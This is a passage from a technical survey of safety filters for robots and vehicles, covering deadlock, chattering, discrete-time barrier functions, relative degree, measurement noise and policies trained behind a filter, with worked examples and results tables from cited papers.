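Rostomyan and colleagues use a single central controller for robots on fixed corridors that cross. Its quadratic program balances departure from the proposed accelerations against a term from a yielding matrix Q, whose entry q₁₂ sets how strongly robot 1 has priority over robot 2. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, robot 2 tends to yield.

They prove that the robots can't all be at rest, with zero acceleration and none of them through the crossing, if two conditions hold:

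- When all the robots are stationary, every controller proposes a positive acceleration.
- At least one robot k has priority over every other robot j, so that q_kj is positive and larger than q_jk.

The proof relies on the barrier function including each robot's braking distance. Because that distance depends on the square of the speed, a small acceleration from a standstill does not immediately change it. The barrier rule therefore puts no limit on acceleration at that instant, and the cost functions alone determine it. Under the two conditions, they make at least one robot start moving. At least one would also start without the yielding matrix, as long as the proposals were positive. The matrix makes identical robots behave differently, which determines which one goes first.

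Rostomyan and colleagues allow the program to break the barrier rule by some amount so that it always has a solution, and they enlarge the protected zone to compensate. In their simulation the zone has a radius of 4 metres. For robots of radius 1 metre on paths that cross at a right angle, the geometry requires a radius of only a little over 1.4 metres. The enlargement is sufficient if the violation never exceeds a certain bound, but they give no value for that bound in the simulation.

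There is reason to check this, because the ring argument from the single-agent case has a counterpart here. Suppose robot 1 goes first from some starting positions and robot 2 goes first from others. If the controller is continuous, neither robot goes first from some start in between, so either both stall or the margin fails. A fixed order would avoid this, but Rostomyan and colleagues present the flexible order as an advantage.

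The simulations used only two robots, both starting from rest 30 metres from the crossing. Swapping the matrix entries reversed the order in which they crossed. When the robot with priority broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other went through first.

### Coordination learned in training

A team can also learn to avoid deadlocks. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024), agents train with decentralised safety filters in place and receive a signal when their filter intervenes. If an agent heads straight for its target, its filter and its neighbour's may block them both, so the agents have to learn, by communicating, to take other routes. The filters still enforce safety, but there is no proof that the team will make progress.

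*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compares learned policies with conventional rules for warehouse robots, mostly on grids. Learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots trained with shared information and then acted independently. In simple layouts, or where there was plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation. Robots on a grid move from cell to cell, so these results provide little evidence about robots that creep towards a barrier in continuous space.

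## Chattering caused by switching and by looking one step ahead

Chattering, like deadlock, can start when a controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, but in chattering each correction returns the system to a state where the filter accepts the controller's proposal again. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot following a reference movement that required it to reach forward into an obstacle. The filter stopped the hand short of its target, so the policy reached forward again and the robot oscillated violently. Its motion was jerky even when it broke no constraint. Retraining the policy can reduce this conflict, but much of the chattering comes from how the filter works.

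### Switching to a backup and back

In the earlier wall example, a switching filter that decides ten times a second sends the point back and forth between 5 and 15 centimetres from the wall, at 1 metre per second each way. Deciding more often shortens the movement but requires the motor to accelerate the point harder. At 100 decisions a second the point moves only 1 centimetre each way, but its velocity has to change by 2 metres per second every hundredth of a second, an acceleration about 20 times that of gravity.

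The alternation also depends on what the backup does. If the backup stops the point instead of reversing it, the point stays at 5 centimetres and the applied action stays at zero. Some machines cannot use such a backup, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air and has to turn away instead.

Looking further ahead before switching doesn't help in the wall model. Gatekeeper, a switching filter that looks for the longest safe stretch of the controller's own behaviour, finds no safe stretch at 5 centimetres and a single safe step at 15, so it alternates in the same way. Looking further ahead does help when the danger will pass. Kim and colleagues simulated a car in a clear lane, with another vehicle in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it. The backup manoeuvre was a change to the empty lane. A filter that checked only one step ahead started this lane change unnecessarily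 and let the controller's proposals through on 67.5 per cent of steps, averaged over five runs, while Gatekeeper let them all through.

Some backups make the swings larger than necessary. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that compute in advance every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure. The same computation yields a backup that moves away from danger as fast as possible, so it often uses the strongest action available. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and it makes the motion jittery when the filter also switches abruptly. Borquez and colleagues instead work out all the actions that keep the system safe in each state, and they design two smoother filters that use this set to choose a safe action close to the proposed one.

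In the wall model, the closest safe action at 5 centimetres is to move forwards at 0.5 metres per second, which takes the point exactly to the wall, where it stays. A barrier filter with a = 5 per second starts to slow the point earlier, at 20 centimetres. From 5 centimetres, it halves the distance at each step, to 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The velocity falls from 0.25 to 0.125 metres per second and never changes sign, so the point no longer chatters, but it now hugs the boundary.

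### Waiting before handing control back

Designers who want to keep a switching filter can delay handing control back to the controller. Bastani instead hands it back as soon as it is safe, so that a running robot that has slowed down does not have to stop completely. This helps the robot make progress, but it also makes the filter switch back and forth as fast as possible when the controller keeps pushing outwards.

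One way to delay the return is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. In the wall model, the backup could take over when the next forward step would hit the wall and hand back control only when the point is at least 50 centimetres away. The point would then retreat for five steps and advance for five.

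Another way to limit switching is a minimum dwell time, which requires the backup to run for a fixed period once it has started. A safety filter can always prolong the backup's run, because the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, but it cannot safely do the same for the controller. Gatekeeper has something like a dwell time if it searches only occasionally, since it stays with the backup until the next search. With one search per second, the point in the wall model would alternately retreat for a second and advance for a second.

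The measure of chattering from the earlier wall example makes it possible to compare these options. Until 2023, researchers had described chattering only qualitatively, according to Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. Written out, their measure is

√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_(k−1)) / Δt‖² ),

where u_k is the applied action at step k and Δt is the length of a step. The table applies it to ten seconds of the wall model, starting 5 centimetres from the wall, with ten decisions a second.

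| Filter | Reversals | Distance from the wall | Measure of chattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, backup reverses | 99 | 5 to 15 cm | 199 |
| The same, hands back at 50 cm | 19 | 5 to 55 cm | 87 |
| The same, backup runs for at least 1 s | 9 | 5 to 105 cm | 60 |
| Switching, backup stops | 0 | 5 cm | 0 |
| Barrier filter, a = 5 | 0 | 5 cm, shrinking towards 0 | 1.4 |

Delaying the return reduces the number of reversals but makes each excursion longer. Scores are comparable only between runs with the same step length and duration. At 100 decisions a second, the filter in the top row would score about 6,300, although the point would move a tenth as far. A filter that never lets the system move scores zero.

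Dwell times have a second purpose, which is to stop the switching itself from making a system unstable. Two controllers that are each stable on their own can drive a system further and further from its goal if a filter alternates between them too quickly. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a sufficient dwell time for an algorithm that learns which of several controllers works best. The number of steps τ must satisfy

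τ > log κ / log(1/ρ),

which is the same as κ·ρ^τ < 1. Here κ limits how much the state can grow after a switch, and ρ is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step. If κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, each controller has to run for at least 14 steps.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies a looser version of this idea to a robot that switches between a high-performance controller and a more trustworthy one. It requires only that the average time between switches be long enough, and it uses this condition to decide when to switch back to the high-performance controller. Some switches can therefore happen in quick succession, which suits a safety filter because it must be able to intervene immediately in an emergency.

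Waiting longer between switches usually worsens performance. In the simulations in *Switched Optimal Control with Dwell Time Constraints* (2025), raising the minimum dwell time from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds reduced the number of switches but increased the value of the cost function being minimised.

### When a barrier filter acts in steps

A barrier filter can also chatter if its decay rate is too high for its step length. Suppose the point starts 6 centimetres from the wall, with a = 15 per second and a step of 0.1 seconds. The filter caps the point's speed at 0.9 metres per second. At that speed the point travels 9 centimetres in one step and ends up 3 centimetres beyond the wall. The filter then moves the point back at 0.45 metres per second, which leaves it 1.5 centimetres in front of the wall. The next step takes it 0.75 centimetres beyond the wall again.

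The barrier rule was meant to prevent this, but its proof assumes that the filter updates the cap continuously as the point approaches. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) that a filter running in steps certifies only the instant at which it solves its program, not the rest of the step.

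While the filter is correcting, the wall model follows

h(next) = (1 − a·Δt)·h(now).

If a·Δt is less than 1, the point approaches the wall without crossing it. If a·Δt equals 1, the point lands on the wall in one step. Between 1 and 2, it crosses the wall at every step, but by less each time. Above 2, it never settles. With a = 25 and a start at 3 centimetres, the point is beyond the wall every second step, by up to 6 centimetres, for as long as the controller runs.

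The decay rate a should therefore be at most 1/Δt, which is 10 per second for a filter that acts ten times a second. This limits how much a high decay rate can help against wind. A steady push of speed d moves the resting point d/a beyond the boundary, so a push of 0.1 metres per second moves it 1 centimetre beyond at a = 10. Reducing this distance without a margin requires a filter that runs faster.

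Real filters also act late, because measuring the state, solving the program and sending the command take time. If the filter in the wall model uses a measurement one step old, a·Δt has to be at most 1/4 to keep the point from crossing the wall. With a = 5, which was safe without the delay, a point that starts at rest 5 centimetres away goes 1.25 centimetres beyond the wall before it returns.

A filter can avoid the problem by checking the next state instead of the current rate of change. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the standard form of this rule,

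h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

which keeps h from becoming negative at any step. In the wall model, γ is a·Δt. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) shows how to derive such a rule from the continuous one. For the simple barrier rule it gives

h(next) ≥ e^(−a·Δt)·h(now).

At 6 centimetres with a = 15, this rule would let the point move at 0.47 metres per second instead of 0.9, and the point would stop 1.3 centimetres short of the wall. The rule never lets the point cross, no matter how large a is, but the filter has to predict h at the next step, which usually makes the constraint nonlinear in the action. The program then takes longer to solve, and Brunke and colleagues say this is why engineers still commonly run continuous-time filters in steps.

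The system can also leave the safe set between two safe steps. Suppose a point moves at 20 metres per second and the filter acts ten times a second, so each step covers 2 metres. If a step starts and ends on the edge of a disc of radius 1.5 metres, h is zero at both ends and the discrete rule holds, but the straight path between them reaches 38 centimetres into the disc.

Several papers close this gap with a margin. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) tightens the barrier rule by a bound on the error that can build up during a step. A larger bound requires stronger corrections, so the goal is the smallest bound that still works. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin to the condition on the next step and proves that the system is then safe at all times.

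The alternative is to change when the filter acts. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough step restores the barrier condition. Its bound assumes that the state moves away from the last measurement as fast as possible, so the steps it requires may be much shorter than necessary. The paper therefore also proposes an event-triggered filter, which updates when a set condition is met instead of at fixed intervals.

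### Correcting only the next action

A filter that minimises only the next correction tends to intervene late, when a system with momentum needs a large correction. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second, its brakes can slow it at up to 5 metres per second squared, and its controller never proposes braking. The filter can let the cart roll until it is 40 centimetres from the wall, but must then apply the brakes fully for 0.4 seconds.

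If the filter had started braking at 2 metres, 1 metre per second squared would have been enough. Braking at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds, so the squared correction summed over time is b²·(v/b) = b·v, which is 10 for the late stop and 2 for the early one. From the 2-metre mark, the early stop takes 2 seconds and the late stop takes 1.2.

The late filter made no correction until the last 40 centimetres. This was the smallest possible correction at each moment before then, but it led to the hardest stop. Oh and colleagues' "perfect" filter, which passes every proposal that keeps the system in the largest safe set, would do the same.

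If the controller also pushes forwards, the filter may alternate between correcting its proposals and letting them through. After a correction, the next proposal is acceptable again, and the one-step objective doesn't count the correction that will follow. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that the resulting rapid changes can threaten safety, because the filter's guarantee depends on a model of the machine that engineers may never have checked at such high frequencies.

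The barrier function can supply some of the foresight that a filter looking one step ahead lacks. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports tests in which a person raced a real car round an oval track while a filter with a learned barrier function adjusted the commands. As the driver approached the edge of the track, the filter changed the requested steering by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. It also slowed the car before a turn, which a purely short-sighted filter would not have done.

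### Planning the corrections over several steps

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues change the objective of the predictive filter so that it includes later corrections too. The filter minimises

Σ w(j)·‖p_j − u_j‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1,

where p_j is the action the controller is expected to propose j steps from now, u_j is the planned action, and w(j) is a weight. With M = 1 this is the ordinary predictive filter. In their experiments w(j) = 0.85^j, so the tenth correction counts for 23 per cent as much as the first.

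The controller's future proposals depend on where the system will be, so the filter estimates them by running the controller on the model for M steps without filtering. This works for a neural network but not for a human operator, whose future commands the filter cannot compute this way. The estimate can also be poor, because the unfiltered simulation may reach states that the filtered system never will.

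The old guarantee still holds under the new objective. Whether a plan is valid doesn't depend on the objective, so the filter can still reuse the rest of its last valid plan and add one action from the terminal set's controller at the end.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure the effect with four numbers. They assess chattering and jerkiness by the rate-of-change measure from the wall-model table and the largest single correction. They assess how much the filter intervenes by the total size of the corrections (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the number of steps with a correction at least 10 per cent of the size of the applied action.

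The filter was tested on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, with a classical linear controller. The drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to each side every ten seconds, while the filter kept it within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 metres per second. The action was a target position, so corrections are in metres. Each filter was flown five times, for 497 steps at 25 steps a second.

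| Mean over five flights | No filter | One step | One step, penalty on changes | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the action (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Total size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Number of corrections | – | 76 | 299 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

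Planning over ten steps cut the rate of change by 80 per cent and reduced the drone's peak-to-peak oscillation near the limits from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The number of corrections rose from 76 to 194, but the typical correction shrank from roughly 34 to 15 centimetres. Judging the filters only by how often they intervened would therefore have favoured the one that made the drone oscillate most.

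Planning two steps ahead helped much less, with a reduction of 23 per cent. At 25 steps a second, two steps cover 0.08 seconds and ten cover 0.4. The benefit probably depends on whether the plan covers the time the machine needs to slow down, in which case a faster filter would need more steps for the same benefit.

In the simulations, a cart had to follow a moving target while keeping a pole within 9.2 degrees of upright, under a linear controller or one of two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with the one-step filter, planning ahead reduced the rate of change by up to 73 per cent, the largest correction by up to 52 per cent and the total size of corrections by up to 25 per cent. The model was very accurate, so modelling errors were not the main cause of the chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose starting points from which the unfiltered controller broke the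 constraints at least five times, so these figures come from runs in which the controller needed correcting.

The added computation was modest. Solving took about 7 per cent longer with two steps, 22 per cent with five and 60 per cent with ten.

### Penalising changes in the action

Penalising changes in the action is a common way to make predictive controllers smoother, and the drone tests included such a penalty as a comparison. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used one in a filter for miniature racing cars. On the drone, the penalty halved the action's rate of change, but the filter intervened on 60 per cent of steps. In the cart-pole simulations, it made the action about as smooth as planning ahead did, and took 45 per cent more solving time than the plain one-step filter.

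However, the penalty applies even when the controller's actions are safe. In one simulation, the cart followed a target that moved quickly but stayed within the limits. The one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene, but the filter with the penalty changed the actions and pulled the cart well away from its path. A learned controller that relies on quick movements would perform worse everywhere, not only near the boundary.

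A hard limit on how much the action can change per step needs careful tuning, can make the machine less agile, and does not prevent oscillations smaller than the limit.

### Learning what later corrections will cost

The multi-step filter has to plan a whole sequence of actions in every cycle. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, move most of this work to before deployment. They train a neural network W(x) to estimate the total squared correction that the system will still need from state x if the filter chooses its corrections well. The filter then prefers actions for which

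W(next) − W(now) + ‖correction‖² ≤ η,

where η is a small tolerance. A correction now is worthwhile if it reduces the expected later corrections by at least as much. The filter may break this condition at a price, but it may not break the barrier rule, so a badly trained network can make the filter wasteful without making it unsafe.

They tested the method in simulation on a drone that had to fly between two spherical obstacles. In the run they describe in detail, the controller's initial proposal was safe, and an ordinary barrier filter passed it. The new filter corrected it at once, at a cost of 0.72, and so avoided larger corrections later. Over the run, the total cost fell from 218 to 94, and the smallest gap to an obstacle grew from 6 to 22 centimetres. Across 100 starting points that they had not used in training, the mean results were:

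| Filter | Mean total cost of corrections | Mean time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Barrier filter with learned later cost | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The learned filter needed smaller total corrections than the ordinary one from every starting point, and two more networks trained from different random initialisations gave almost the same reduction. Autenrieb and colleagues also tried a barrier filter that used a learned estimate of the task's cost, calculated without the safety constraints, but it reduced the total corrections by only 5.8 per cent.

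The experiment measured the cost of corrections, not how quickly the action changes, so it shows the benefit of looking ahead more directly than any reduction in chattering. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and the simulated drone moved exactly as the filter's model predicted. The network estimates the corrections that one particular controller will need. If a team retrains the controller, the safety proof still holds, but the estimates may be wrong until the team retrains the network too.

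## Chattering where the input barely affects the barrier, and under noise

In the wall and disc models, the action sets the point's velocity, so it affects dh/dt directly. On many machines, a motor or rotor instead sets a force, which changes the velocity first and the position only afterwards. Such a machine can have states where no action affects dh/dt, and a barrier filter can chatter around them even if it runs very fast.

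### Relative degree

The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the action u appears. In the wall model, dh/dt = −u, so the relative degree is one. If u is instead the acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v, where v is the speed, and u first appears in the second derivative, so the relative degree is two. If u is the jerk, the rate of change of the acceleration, the relative degree is three.

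The barrier rule limits dh/dt, so it can restrict the action only where the relative degree is one. Close to other states, the closed-form correction can become large, because its size is the shortfall η divided by ‖b‖, the influence of the input on h. A shortfall of 0.1 needs a correction of 0.1 when the influence is 1, but 10 when the influence is 0.01. When the influence is zero, no correction can make up the shortfall.

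Designers often deal with a relative degree of two by including the speed in h. Suppose a cart on a track has position x and speed v, and the action u sets its acceleration. A typical barrier function is

h = 1 − x² − 2v²,

which keeps x between −1 and 1 metre and allows less speed towards the ends. Its derivative is

dh/dt = −2xv − 4vu,

so the influence is 4|v|. It is 2.8 at the highest permitted speed, and zero whenever the cart stands still.

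A different smooth h would have the same problem. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) proves that the relative degree cannot be one everywhere if the safe set is bounded and h is smooth. The cart's input directly changes its speed but not its position. At the state in the safe set with the lowest position, the boundary is perpendicular to the position axis, so the input can only push the state along the boundary. The same argument works whenever there is some direction in which the input cannot push, so it does not apply to the disc model, whose input can push in every direction.

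### A filter that turns off at the edge

Suppose the cart stands still at x = −1, on the boundary, and the controller proposes 1 metre per second squared to the left, u = −1. The decay rate is 2 per second and the filter acts 100 times a second. The influence is zero, so the barrier rule reads 0 ≥ 0 and the filter passes the proposal. One step later the cart is just outside the safe set and moving left at 1 centimetre per second. The influence is now 0.04, and the rule requires an acceleration of at least 0.52 to the right. After two steps of correction the cart is moving right at about half a millimetre per second, which satisfies the rule, and the filter lets the next proposal through. The applied action over the first seven steps is

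−1, 0.52, 0.53, −1, 0.53, 0.57, −1.

The cart jumps back and forth across the states where the input does not affect the barrier, and it ends each cycle slightly farther outside the safe set.

The corrections are mild here because the cart happens to be moving at several millimetres per second when the filter acts. With h = −0.0005, the rule would require an acceleration of 3 at a leftward speed of 0.1 millimetres per second, and 25.5 at 0.01 millimetres per second. If the motor can produce at most 2, the program has no solution in either case.

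From rest at x = −1, any acceleration to the right above about 0.5 also takes the cart out of the safe set in one step, because the permitted speed at the end of the track is close to zero and the cart gains speed faster than it moves inwards.

### Three repairs from 2024

Brunke and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 paper on filters that run in time steps. They simulated a system fitted to quadrotor data for 15 seconds at 1,000 steps a second. The controller always proposed an action of −0.1, but with an ordinary barrier filter, the applied action swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

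Their first repair adds a penalty to the filter's objective, which becomes

½‖u − p‖² + (r / 2‖b‖²)·‖u − s‖²,

where s is the action of a safe backup controller and r is a weight. When the barrier rule does not bind, the best action is a weighted average of the proposal and the backup,

u = (‖b‖²·p + r·s) / (‖b‖² + r).

With r = 1, the proposal has 99 per cent of the weight when the influence is 10, half when it is 1 and almost none when it is 0.01. When the influence is below a tiny threshold, the filter applies the backup action directly.

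The other two repairs change the barrier. The first shifts or rotates the safe set so that the system reaches states where the input has no influence on the barrier only where the controller is safe without the filter. The designer must then verify the new barrier function, because rotating it may make it invalid. The second replaces the curved boundary with several straight edges, none parallel to the direction in which the input pushes, and gives each edge its own barrier function. The input's influence on each function is then constant and nonzero.

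All three repairs removed the chattering and the violations in simulation. Brunke and colleagues then tested them on a Crazyflie quadrotor that could move only vertically. The filter had to keep the drone off the floor while the controller proposed 5 per cent less thrust than it needed to hover. The paper gives a step length of 0.167 seconds, far longer than in the simulation.

| Filter on the quadrotor | Applied thrust while chattering, relative to hovering (% of weight) | Safety |
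|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | −14 to 37 | left the safe set |
| Penalty added | −0.16 to 2 | stayed inside |
| Rotated safe set | no chattering | stayed inside |
| Five straight edges | no chattering | briefly left the new, smaller set but stayed inside the original |

The straight edges exclude a large part of the original safe set. The penalty also weakens the proposal when the drone moves slowly. In this experiment the influence was about 242 times the drone's vertical speed, r was 75, and the backup action was to hover. The filter therefore halved the proposal at 3.6 centimetres per second and cut it by 93 per cent at 1 centimetre per second, wherever the drone was. A drone hovering still in the middle of the safe set would not respond to any command to move. The paper warns that if the backup cannot bring the system back to states with more influence, the backup stays in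 control for ever. A real drone is never perfectly still, and the one in the experiment did descend.

### Two barriers that never lose influence together

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, supplied the theory that the 2024 paper lacked. They use several barrier functions, chosen so that the input's influence on at least one of them is always above a minimum. A computer search draws random shapes, discards those that extend beyond the original safe set, lose influence or leave the filter without a permitted action, and keeps the largest that remain. For most nonlinear systems, the search can test these conditions only at sampled states, so they might fail between samples.

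The simulation of the cart used h = 1 − x² − 2v², a proposed acceleration of −1 and an acceleration limit of 2. Even at 10,000 steps a second, the filter with this single barrier chattered and left the safe set. The replacement uses two functions whose ellipses overlap and are centred on speeds of −1.27 and 1.33 metres per second. The acceleration stops affecting each function only at the centre speed of its ellipse, and the cart cannot reach either centre speed while it is inside both ellipses. Within the overlap, the acceleration's effect on each function is at least 0.33.

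The overlap keeps about four fifths of the original area and nearly all the positions available to a cart at rest. When the cart stands still at the overlap's left end, the rule forbids any acceleration to the left. The applied action settles at zero, so the cart stops chattering and rests against the boundary for as long as the controller pushes.

Brunke and colleagues also derive how short the filter's steps have to be. Over a step of length Δt, the state can move by at most (F/L)·(e^(L·Δt) − 1), where F is the fastest it can move and L limits how much its rate of change differs between nearby states. The filter can tolerate a movement of a·d/(S·M), where d is the margin by which the designer tightens the safe set, M is the largest influence, and S is how steeply the applied action changes with the state. Setting the first below the second gives

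Δt ≤ (1/L)·ln(1 + a·d·L / (S·M·F)).

With several barrier functions, the strictest of their limits applies. In the simulation at 10,000 steps a second, the two functions needed margins of 0.0002 and 0.0007, which are tiny compared with their maximum value of 1. No margin was large enough for the single barrier, because a chattering filter changes its action so abruptly that S is very large.

The bound can require a much larger margin than safety needs. In the wall model with a = 5 and a top speed of 1 metre per second, S is 5 and M is 1, and the bound reduces to a margin equal to the distance the point covers in one step. At ten steps a second this is 10 centimetres, although the point would be safe without any margin. In the simulation, the margins required at 100 steps a second were so large that the filter's program had no solution. Without the margins, and so without the guarantee, the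 two barriers worked about as well at 100 steps a second as at 10,000.

The final test used a quadrotor with five state variables (two positions, two velocities and its pitch) and two inputs, pitch and thrust. The filter ran 60 times a second while a controller tried to follow an unsafe path. The quadrotor oscillated and left the safe set with a single barrier centred on zero vertical speed, but stayed inside with two barriers, one centred on 2.5 metres per second upwards and the other on 2.5 metres per second downwards. The paper shows one flight for each filter and gives no measure of chattering.

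### Noise turns the filter on and off

So far the filter has had access to the exact state, but in practice it works from measurements. When the cart is nearly at rest at the edge, the sign of the measured speed decides whether the filter intervenes. Speed measurements are often poor because many systems calculate speed from successive positions, as the Crazyflie experiment did. If each position is wrong by about 1 millimetre and the system takes 100 measurements a second, the calculated speed is wrong by about 14 centimetres per second. The filter would then turn on and off at random, and it would divide by an estimate of the input's influence on the barrier that comes from the same noisy speed.

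There may be no action that is safe for every state consistent with the measurements. Suppose the cart is at x = −1 and its velocity is somewhere between 10 cm/s to the left and 10 cm/s to the right. If it is moving left at 10 cm/s, the rule requires an acceleration of at least 0.6, but if it is moving right at 10 cm/s, the rule allows at most 0.4.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reviews the existing remedies and the drawbacks of each. "Measurement-robust" barrier functions protect the original safe set, but a system with an ordinary barrier function may not have a measurement-robust one, and they become harder to find as the error grows. "Robust" barrier functions always exist but depend on two settings that do not adapt to the size of the error, so the system may still leave the safe set. A version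 that adapts these settings protects only an enlarged set once the error is large. GUARDIAN considers all the states that the measurements allow, but it needs a direction of action that is safe for all of them, which the cart at the edge does not have. It also works only for systems with a single input.

Noise causes chattering even where the influence is strong. In the wall model the cap on speed is a·h, so with a = 5 an error of 1 centimetre in the distance changes the cap by 5 centimetres per second. A higher relative degree means more terms, often with larger factors. Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, simulates a vehicle that controls its jerk and must stop before a wall. The filter requires

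u ≥ −(3.3x + 6.7v + 4.5a),

where x is now the distance from the wall, v its rate of change and a the acceleration. The measurements of x and v have typical errors of 0.1 metres and 0.3 metres per second. Together these change the required jerk by about 2 metres per second cubed from one step to the next, when the motors can deliver only 3.2.

### Smoothing the applied action

A simple response is to put a low-pass filter between the safety filter and the machine to smooth out rapid changes, but this also delays the braking. In the wall model with a = 5 and a proposed speed of 1 metre per second, the cap starts to bind 20 centimetres from the wall. Suppose the low-pass filter has a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so that the speed completes about 63 per cent of a sudden change in the command within that time. The point then slows too late and goes 6 centimetres beyond the wall. It avoids crossing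 the wall only if the time constant is at most 1/(4a), which is 0.05 seconds here.

Smoothing raises the relative degree by one, because the command now sets how fast the action changes rather than the action itself. A designer can allow for this by differentiating h once more. In the wall model, if the filter controls the rate of change of the speed u, it can treat 5h − u as a second barrier function with its own decay rate of 5. The point never crosses the wall and its speed never jumps, but it must start slowing 40 centimetres from the wall instead of 20.

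*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses this arrangement in a general form. The controller specifies how fast the action should change, the barrier function depends on both the state and the current action, and the filter corrects the rate of change. The paper extends the method to machines whose inputs take effect late. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) passes the action through an added low-pass system, which guarantees a limit on how fast the applied action changes. The paper compares this method with a standard filter and with a penalty on rapid changes in simulations of a wheeled robot. The simulations include no measurement noise, so they show how well the method smooths a filter's own abrupt corrections but not how well it works with noisy sensors.

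### Giving the barrier a memory

Malik smooths the barrier rule instead of the action. One part of the rule depends only on the state, and the other contains the action. Malik replaces the first part with an average of its recent values, weighted toward the newest, and leaves the second unchanged. A noisy measurement therefore has little immediate effect, and the action keeps its full influence.

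Malik ran 50 simulations of the vehicle for each filter, each lasting 6.5 seconds at 200 steps a second. The vehicle started 9.3 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 6 metres per second, and the controller always proposed the strongest jerk towards the wall. Chattering is measured by total variation, the sum of the sizes of the changes in the applied action over a run.

| Filter | Safe runs | Mean closest distance to the wall | Total variation |
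|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without a margin | 64% | 1 cm | 2,186 |
| Ordinary, with a 5 cm margin | 100% | 6 cm | 2,178 |
| With memory and the same margin | 100% | 6 cm | 20.9 |
| With a different memory (Bessel) and the same margin | 92% | 3 cm | 46.7 |

The improvement in safety came from the margin, because the ordinary filter with a margin was just as safe as the filter with memory. The memory reduced total variation by 99 per cent. With 50 runs, a failure rate of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

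Malik also tested smoothing the measured distance before the barrier calculation. This failed in every run, and the vehicle ended 176 metres beyond the wall, exactly where 6.5 seconds of uninterrupted jerk towards the wall would have taken it with no safety filter. Smoothing the distance this way removes the action from the rule, so the safety filter cannot act. Smoothing the estimated state and then calculating the action's influence on the barrier from a model of the vehicle would avoid this problem, but Malik did not test that design. Malik also did not test the 2025 method of smoothing the action, so there is no direct comparison between the two approaches.

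Malik claims in places that the method keeps the system exactly within the original safe set, but the theorem guarantees only a slightly larger set. In the wall model, it guarantees that the point goes beyond the wall by no more than its speed times T, the time constant of the memory. At 1 metre per second and a time constant of 1/14 of a second, this is about 7 centimetres, which the designer has to add to the margin.

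The theorem also does not fully cover the simulations. At the start, the rule required a jerk of more than 9 metres per second cubed, about three times the limit. The theorem assumes that the memory's rates match the barrier's decay rates, but in the simulations the memory's rate was 14 per second and the decay rates were about 1.5. It also assumes that the state-dependent part of the rule changes at a limited rate, and random measurement errors violate this assumption.

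The Bessel version lets more noise through, which may be why it failed. Malik attributes the failures to a longer delay, but with the matrices in the paper, the Bessel version delays slow changes by about 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.21 seconds for the version that was always safe.

A longer memory has diminishing returns. If the measurement errors at different steps are independent, doubling the averaging time reduces their effect on the action by only about 30 per cent but doubles the distance the designer has to add to the margin.

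## How policies trained behind a filter behave

In most of the earlier examples the controller was fixed, and adding a filter did not change what it proposed. A learned policy can adapt to its filter, but only if the filter runs during training. If a team trains the policy alone and adds the filter at deployment, the policy will face corrections that were absent from training. If the team instead includes the filter in the training environment from the start, the policy may learn to rely on it.

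The wall model shows how leaning develops. If the point is 20 centimetres from the wall and the decay rate is 1 per second, the filter caps its speed at 0.2 metres per second. A policy that proposes 0.2, 1 or 50 metres per second moves the same way and earns the same reward, so trial and error does not push it back towards 0.2. The proposals produce different motion only when someone switches the filter off.

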